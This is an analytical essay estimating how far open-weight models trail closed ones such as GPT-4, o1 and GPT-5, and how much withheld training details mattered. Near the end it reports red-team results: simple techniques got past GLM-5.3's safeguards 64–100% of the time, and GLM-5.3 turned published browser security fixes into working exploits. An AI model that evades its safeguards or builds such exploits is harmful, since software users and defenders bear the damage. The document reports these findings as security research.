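DeepMind, a closed developer, had trained a better model than GPT-3 by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. OPT-175B followed 16 months later, so the gap between closed and open developers was much wider than the two to five months after GPT-4. Everyone had GPT-3's details, so the gap must have come from differences in money, staff and willingness to release.

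### Compute, money and the decision to release

Llama 3.1 405B is direct evidence that a developer could catch up with GPT-4 without using its design. Meta built a dense model rather than the mixture of experts that leaks about GPT-4 described, and used about 1.8 times GPT-4's estimated compute.

If Meta needed all of that extra compute because it didn't know OpenAI's methods, the added cost was modest. At $2 per chip-hour, Meta's final run would have cost about $52 million, including $23 million for the extra compute. Without the extra compute, the run would have taken about 37 days at full speed instead of 67, and Meta might also have saved time on its experiments. Some of the extra compute went toward a better model, since Llama scored three points higher than GPT-4.

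DeepSeek-V3, released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, beat GPT-4 with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. DeepSeek had found a more efficient training method without seeing OpenAI's, so by the end of 2024 the details OpenAI withheld were of little use to anyone trying to reach GPT-4's level.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from know-how statistically. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

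ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, adjusted for guessing, and c is its training compute. δ stands for progress that all developers share, ν for the developer's own advantage (the "secret sauce"), and ε for effects specific to the model. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is zero at 50% and rises as the score approaches 100%.

Mertens and colleagues found that ten times more compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, while shared progress raised it by about 0.7 over the period. On those figures, the nearly 50-fold increase in compute between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 405B would raise the log-odds by about 1.3. That increase alone would raise a score of 50% to about 79%, while shared progress alone would raise it to about 67%. For the best models in the sample, they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute.

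The study also gives a rough measure of OpenAI's advantage. The ratio of two developers' efficiency is 10^(Δν/β), where Δν is the difference between their values of ν. For OpenAI and Meta the ratio is about 2.2, so OpenAI would need less than half as much compute as Meta for the same score. But the standard error on OpenAI's figure is so large that the true ratio could easily be one. Closed developers don't publish their compute, so the study used an outsider's estimates for their largest models.

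Secret methods mattered much more for small models than for large ones. Some developers of small models were up to 61 times as efficient as others, and two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of 40. Companies evidently have a lot to hide about making cheap models, but a developer trying to match GPT-4 in 2023 mainly needed scale.

Scale depended on chips, which were scarce. Fanelli said in the interview that even someone who obtained GPT-4's weights probably couldn't serve more than 30,000 to 50,000 customers, because there weren't enough chips for sale. Older chips would also have slowed training. Llama 3.1 405B's final run took a little over two months on H100s and would have taken about seven on the same number of A100s, assuming the same 40% utilisation. A company that started such a run on the day of GPT-4's launch would have finished it in October 2023,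 with post-training still to do.

Chips and money explain why matching GPT-4 took most of a year, but they don't explain why open models came later than closed ones. Several companies had models at GPT-4's level by March 2024, and any of them could have published the weights. If Google had done so with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an open model would have matched GPT-4 in 11 months.

Mistral is an even clearer example, because it released open models but kept its best one closed. In February 2024, Mistral Large came within a point of the June version of GPT-4 with about half of GPT-4's estimated compute. Mistral, which was founded after GPT-4's launch, offered the model only through an API. Wang described Mistral's smaller open models as free marketing for the closed ones. Five months after launching Mistral Large, the company released the weights of its successor, Mistral Large 2.

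Meta had the money to train such a model and a business that did not depend on selling access to it. Fanelli called the Llama and Mistral models "a GPU donation to the public". Epoch AI notes that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay entitled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but that Meta later began to back away from the strategy. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark only through an API. The date on which open models caught up with GPT-4 therefore depended partly on Meta's policy at the time.

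### How long a withheld method keeps its value

Another way to estimate the effect is to ask how quickly the rest of the field makes a secret unnecessary. Suppose OpenAI's hidden method lets a developer reach GPT-4's level with an amount of compute C, and that public methods need k times as much. If public methods improve by a factor of g each year, then after t years they need kC / gᵗ. A follower with a budget of C can match GPT-4 when that falls to C, so gᵗ = k and

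t = ln k / ln g

If knowing the secret halves the compute needed (k = 2) and the field triples its efficiency each year (g = 3), then t is 0.693 / 1.099, or 0.63 years, so the field would need about 7.6 months to make up for not knowing it.

Estimates of g vary widely. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* considers only better algorithms, with data and model size held fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates g from the falling price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that includes post-training. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the cheapest model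 to reach each level of ability between 2023 and 2025.

| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Value of a secret that halves compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 17.7 months |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7 | 8.4 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3 | 7.6 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5 | 6.7 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 (80% interval 2–50) | 3.6 months |
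| MIRI | 16–60 | 2–3 months |

The figure for Mertens and colleagues comes from converting their result that shared progress multiplied efficiency by 7.5 between the first and last parts of their sample. The midpoints of those two parts are about 20 months apart.

For a company chasing GPT-4, the lowest estimate is probably too low, because followers could also use better data and post-training. The highest may be too high, because it depends on the model that used the least compute at each level, and some of those models scored well because of distillation or training aimed at the tests. DeepSeek-V2 provides a rough check. Fourteen months after GPT-4's launch, it passed the June version of GPT-4 with about a twentieth of the estimated compute, which implies a rate of about 14 times a year. Given the uncertainty in GPT-4's compute, the rate could be anywhere from 6 to 27. A value of g between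 3 and 10 seems reasonable, which makes a secret technique that halves compute equivalent to four to eight months of progress.

But a report as full as the GPT-3 paper might not have halved the compute other developers needed. OpenAI's 2.2-fold advantage over Meta, if it exists, reflects everything OpenAI knew, and much of that would not fit in a report. If disclosure saves only 8% of the compute, as the GPT-3 case studies suggest, then k is about 1.09 and, at g = 3, secrecy lengthened the lag by less than a month.

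The formula also assumes that the follower's budget never grows. In reality, budgets were rising quickly. If a follower's compute grows by a factor of h each year, the time becomes

t = ln k / ln(g × h)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the compute of the largest training runs at about five times a year. With h = 5, keeping secret a method that halves the compute needed would delay rivals by 3.1 months at g = 3 and 2.1 months at g = 10. The training compute for Meta's largest model grew nearly 50-fold in the year to July 2024, and at that rate the delay would be less than two months. For secrecy to explain all 11 months that closed rivals needed to catch up, with g = 3 and h = 5, the withheld facts would have had to reduce the compute needed about twelvefold.

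Other assumptions could make the formula underestimate a secret's value. It treats k as the same at every scale, but some methods improve efficiency more at larger scales. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the source of that experiment, suggests that measured progress may depend more on growing compute than on time. If so, a follower that waited without increasing its compute budget would gain less than the usual estimates of g imply.

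The formula also treats g as fixed, but secrecy can lower it because researchers improve public methods partly by reading each other's papers. If general secrecy reduced g from 3 to 2, the same twofold advantage from a secret method would last 12 months instead of 7.6. One company withholding its methods would hardly change g, but a whole industry doing so might.

Finally, the formula counts only compute. If a follower is waiting for chips to arrive or for engineers to get a cluster working, a more efficient method may save it money without bringing the release date forward. Knowing a fact can also save months of trial and error without saving any compute in the final run, and GPT-4's data recipe is the most likely example.

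### How large the effect could have been

Secrecy may have lengthened the lag substantially, because the report withheld details of the training data. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain most of the field's gains in efficiency, and a proven data mixture would have let rivals skip some of their experiments. Even Google, which had money, chips and excellent researchers, took 11 months to match GPT-4.

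Wang and Fanelli made a similar argument from experience. Wang said that training very large models depends on hard-won expertise in running clusters. Fanelli noted that Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, yet he judged their models to be still only at the level of GPT-3.5. Mertens and colleagues also think know-how may spread more slowly than people often assume, because part of it stays inside companies.

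However, a fuller report would not have conveyed most of that expertise. The GPT-3 paper included no code and did not explain how to keep a cluster running. The two podcasters also misjudged the trend. Wang said that the gap was widening and that no open model came close to the original GPT-4, but Llama 3.1 405B had matched it by the time the interview appeared in August 2024.

The argument that secrecy had little effect is that other causes explain well when the followers caught up. Closed rivals caught up in about the time it takes to assemble a large cluster, train a model and test it. Open models followed within months, as soon as a company with enough chips chose to give its model away. Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to match the March version of GPT-4 and the first to exceed the central estimate of GPT-4's compute. Meta had its own scaling laws, and GPT-4's approximate size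 was available online by mid-2023. The best direct estimates are that published settings save a few per cent of compute and a couple of weeks.

The evidence better supports a small effect than a large one. Secrecy most likely lengthened the lag by one to three months, though anything from a few weeks to about six months is possible. The GPT-3 estimates that favour a small effect may understate it, because they cover settings and code but not a description of the data. A good description could have saved even Meta some weeks of experiments. With a fuller report, the first open model at GPT-4's level would probably have arrived 10 to 15 months after the launch, instead of 13 to 16.

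## The lag behind later closed models

Open developers have taken roughly half as long to match later closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as they took to match GPT-4. If secrecy seriously held them back, they should have fallen further behind, because the leading closed developers did not resume publishing their training recipes after GPT-4, and disclosure across the industry was falling by 2025. Most of the reduction in the lag had come by early 2025, though, and the evidence since then is mixed.

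### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of its reasoning model. As with GPT-4, OpenAI kept the size, data and training method secret, but it also hid the model's reasoning and showed customers only a summary and the final answer. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding it. A rival that wanted to distil o1 could collect its answers but not the reasoning behind them.

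OpenAI did reveal the main idea, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. The results kept improving with more of this training and more time to reason. Outsiders also had two earlier clues, according to Cloutier and colleagues: an OpenAI paper on rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning, and the research that every major laboratory was publishing by mid-2024 on giving models more computation when they answer.

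DeepSeek still had to discover which version of the idea worked, and its paper on R1 describes a surprisingly simple one. DeepSeek started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and had it write several answers to each of many problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program could check the result. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The training algorithm compared each answer with the others for the same problem, so DeepSeek didn't have to train a second large network to judge them.

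Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME, a competition mathematics test, from 15.6% to 71.0% without any human examples of reasoning. The model also learned to write increasingly long chains of reasoning, but these were hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To make R1 usable, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then added further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

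DeepSeek also reported trying two methods that did not work well enough at scale. One rewarded individual steps, as in OpenAI's earlier paper, and the other was a search method borrowed from game-playing programs. A full account of o1 might have spared DeepSeek those experiments, assuming OpenAI had used neither method.

R1 came out on 20 January 2025. Raschka puts it 130 days behind at release, which is exactly the time since o1-preview. This case comes closer to isolating the effect of a secret method than GPT-4 does, because DeepSeek already had a strong base model and the extra training took little compute compared with pre-training. But secrecy can't account for all 130 days. DeepSeek had released V3 only 25 days before R1, so even with OpenAI's recipe it might have released R1 only a few weeks earlier, unless it had built it on an older base model.

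Cloutier and colleagues give a later date for the match. On their tests for this period, which include AIME and the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, R1 began 12.1 points behind o1. DeepSeek's May 2025 update closed the gap, and they give the lag as 8.5 months. That period starts with the release of o1-preview, although they call the closed model "o1". If they tested the full o1, which appeared on 17 December 2024, the lag from its release was only 5.3 months.

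### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI has measured the general lag twice on the ECI. The first study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each capability level, then averaged over the levels. The second, from early 2026, averaged over days instead. Both studies counted statistical ties as matches, so the first treats DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, even though it scored a point lower.

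Another comparison, from spring 2026, measures the lag separately on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score, such as 50%, and an open model first reaching it. Repeating this at intervals of about five points produced roughly 110 usable lags. The comparison dates each lag to when the open model reached the score, which makes recent and older lags fairly comparable.

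Government testers have concentrated on hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and several simulated networks to break into. One network requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. It then looked for earlier closed models that had done about as well. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made a similar comparison for GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on a version of the ECI built from hacking tests.

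| Source | What the figure covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1–5.3) |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 if the open model must score strictly higher |
| 17-benchmark comparison | Public tests, spring 2026 | 4–6 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison | Private tests, spring 2026 | 8–10 months |
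| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Epoch AI's headline for its first study rounds the lag down to three months. The second study's figure of four months does not show that the lag grew, because the method changed and the first study's interval easily includes the second result.

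The largest difference in the table is between public and private tests, and it comes from a single comparison that used the same method for both. Training aimed at public tests probably explains some of it, and poor hosting of open models during private tests may explain some of the rest.

The lag also depends on the type of task, even within hacking. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence, because it has few networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of what it is doing in a long task. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

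Raschka's two figures differ because they describe different open models. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model in the world, and Amazon's Ergo was the best from an American company. Ergo was almost three months further behind the closed models. The closed laboratories withheld the same details from both companies, so the missing details can't explain that difference.

Lambert (2026), who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, is sceptical of all such averages in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. In February he put the gap at about six months, and he considered six to nine months the most likely range in future. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), he adds that the tasks people care about shift every 12 to 18 months. Closed developers are now moving into fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where training data is mostly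 private and few benchmarks exist. He expects open models to struggle there, and the published lags would largely not reflect that.

### Whether the lag has grown

The most direct way to compare later closed models with GPT-4 is to measure the lag behind each on the same index. The table uses Epoch AI's May 2026 scores and shows the time from each closed model's release to the release of the first open model with a higher score.

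| Closed model | Released | ECI | First open model above it | Time to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March version) | 14 March 2023 | 126.0 | Llama 3.1 405B | 16.3 months |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.8 | Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version) | 7.2 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6 | 8.4 months |

The later lags would be shorter if near misses counted as matches. The May 2025 version of R1 came within a point of o1 after 5.3 months, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of o3 after 7.5 months, and GLM-5.1 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5 after eight months. Whether or not near misses count, the lag fell sharply after GPT-4 but did not fall again between o1 and GPT-5, and may have risen slightly.

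Cloutier and colleagues find a much steeper decline, with lags of 19.7, 8.5 and 4.8 months for their three eras, and they conclude that the catch-up time halves in each. The last figure is the time Kimi K2.6 took to pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They chose Opus 4.5 because experts regard it as the first really reliable model for agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the paper's own tests, and an open model took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

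On the ECI, Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, no higher than GPT-5 had scored three and a half months earlier. The same Kimi model is therefore 4.8 months behind in the analysis that measures from Opus 4.5 and 8.4 months behind in the one that measures from GPT-5. If the lag is measured from the full o1 in the middle era and from GPT-5 in the last, it grows from 5.3 to 8.4 months instead of shrinking. Three data points whose trend reverses this easily are not enough to show that the lag regularly halves.

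The 17-benchmark comparison also suggests that the lag has grown. Its lags were shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and have risen since on both public and private tests. The two sets share no benchmarks, so no single test can explain the agreement. However, developers reported some of the older scores themselves, and an AI model made many of the first judgements about which data points to accept.

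In hacking, by contrast, the lag has shrunk, with AISI's range falling from 6–10 months to 4–7. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later found that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well on three new simulated networks as a Claude model from June. Raschka's lags at release show no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

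### What the trend can show about secrecy

The lag has stayed within a range of a few months for about two years, even though developers of open models lacked the details of GPT-4, then of o1, then of the agents that came later. If missing details slowed them a great deal, the lag should have grown with each new generation of secret methods, so its stability counts against a large and growing effect.

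Secrecy could still be having a modest effect. It probably added one to three months to the lag behind GPT-4, and an effect of that size could easily go unnoticed when measurements of the lag range from three to ten months. It would also make up a larger share of the lag now, since two months is a quarter of an eight-month lag but only an eighth of a 16-month one.

The series is also weak evidence about the effect of withholding, because disclosure by the leading companies barely changed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already withholding the training details of their best models in 2023. Average disclosure fell later, but mostly among companies and on questions that had little to do with how frontier models are trained. The leaders never published fully during these years, so there is no period of full disclosure to use as a comparison.

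Meanwhile several other things changed, most of them in the followers' favour:

- **Distillation** probably explains a large part of the followers' ability to keep up, in Lambert's view, but it matters less as training shifts towards reinforcement learning.
- **Training material** became something to buy. According to Lambert, American leaders pay enormous sums for new environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and followers often buy the same ones later at a steep discount.
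- **Open publication** continued among the followers. DeepSeek released R1's method along with its weights, and Lambert describes Chinese laboratories as routinely building on one another's work.
- **Benchmark training** probably makes the measured lag shorter than the real one.

The top American laboratories have far more money for research, computing and data, and Lambert says many people expected their lead to widen as a result. One reason it hasn't, he suggests, is that performance rises by roughly a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, so even a huge advantage in resources produces a fairly small advantage in results.

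A steady lag could therefore mean that secrecy has little effect, or that distillation and open publication happen to offset its effect. The trend alone can't show which. R1 is better evidence because the hidden method was the main obstacle, and one company, DeepSeek, overcame it in about four months. But R1 is only one case, and DeepSeek was an unusually capable follower.

### Withholding the model itself

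All the lags above compare open models with closed models that the public could use. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, also reported that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and that some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

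This is a different kind of secrecy from the omissions in the GPT-4 report, and it leaves followers with much less.

| What the developer withholds | Example | What followers still get |
|---|---|---|
| Training details | GPT-4 | Full answers, test scores, proof that it works |
| Training details and reasoning | o1 | Final answers, test scores, proof that it works |
| General access | Claude Mythos Preview | Published results |
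| The model | Unreleased models of 2026 | Whatever the company announces or staff let slip |

Developers outside a lab can't distil a model they can't query, or use its unpublished scores to set a target. They may still learn that a capability is possible if the lab announces a result.

Lags measured between release dates therefore understate how far open developers trail the best laboratories, a limit Epoch AI acknowledges in its estimate. Adding the time a closed developer held its model before release gives a rough correction. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. If Anthropic had finished Claude Fable 5.1 114 days before releasing it, the delay that Cloutier and colleagues estimate for Claude Fable 5, the lag would be 207 days, or nearly seven months. That is more than double the published figure but far less than the 23 months between the end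 of GPT-4's training and the release of Llama 3.1 405B. The correction is slightly too large, because Moonshot also had its model for some time before publishing the weights.

The measured lag can't be corrected for models that are never released. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped releasing frontier models, open developers would eventually match the last public one, and the measured lag would fall to zero while the real gap kept growing. From late 2026 onwards, a shrinking lag may reflect release policy more than open developers' progress.

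The debate inside the companies is now more about danger than competition, a change from 2023. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of the model. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

### What a lead of a few months allows

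A short lead can be worth a lot of money. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annual revenue after Claude Code, its programming agent, became generally available in May 2025, although open models were never more than months behind. Lambert notes that many customers would gladly switch to a much cheaper open model that did the same job. Closed developers must therefore keep finding valuable tasks that open models can't yet do.

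The clearest safety use of a lead is to repair software before attackers get the same tools. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself, and limited access to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, reports that those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within about five months, Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, an open model with strong abilities of the same kind. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

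Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing a competitor's model as dangerous, but CAISI and Epoch AI also rank the GLM models among the most capable open models at hacking. The five-month lag was real, and somebody used that time, but it came from restricting access to Mythos Preview and from the time a follower ordinarily needs. Hiding the model's parameter count or data mixture would have mattered much less.

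A closed model's lead is long enough to protect users only if defenders can find a flaw, write the fix and get users to install it before a comparable open model appears. The later steps are often the slow ones. When the "Black October" wave of critical vulnerabilities arrived in 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that emergency response teams were under strain.

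Publishing a security fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3. For six successive versions of the Firefox browser, the model turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks, for about $1,000 of computing each. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed. Both browsers now update weekly, but GLM-5.3 built each attack in less than two days. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them faster.
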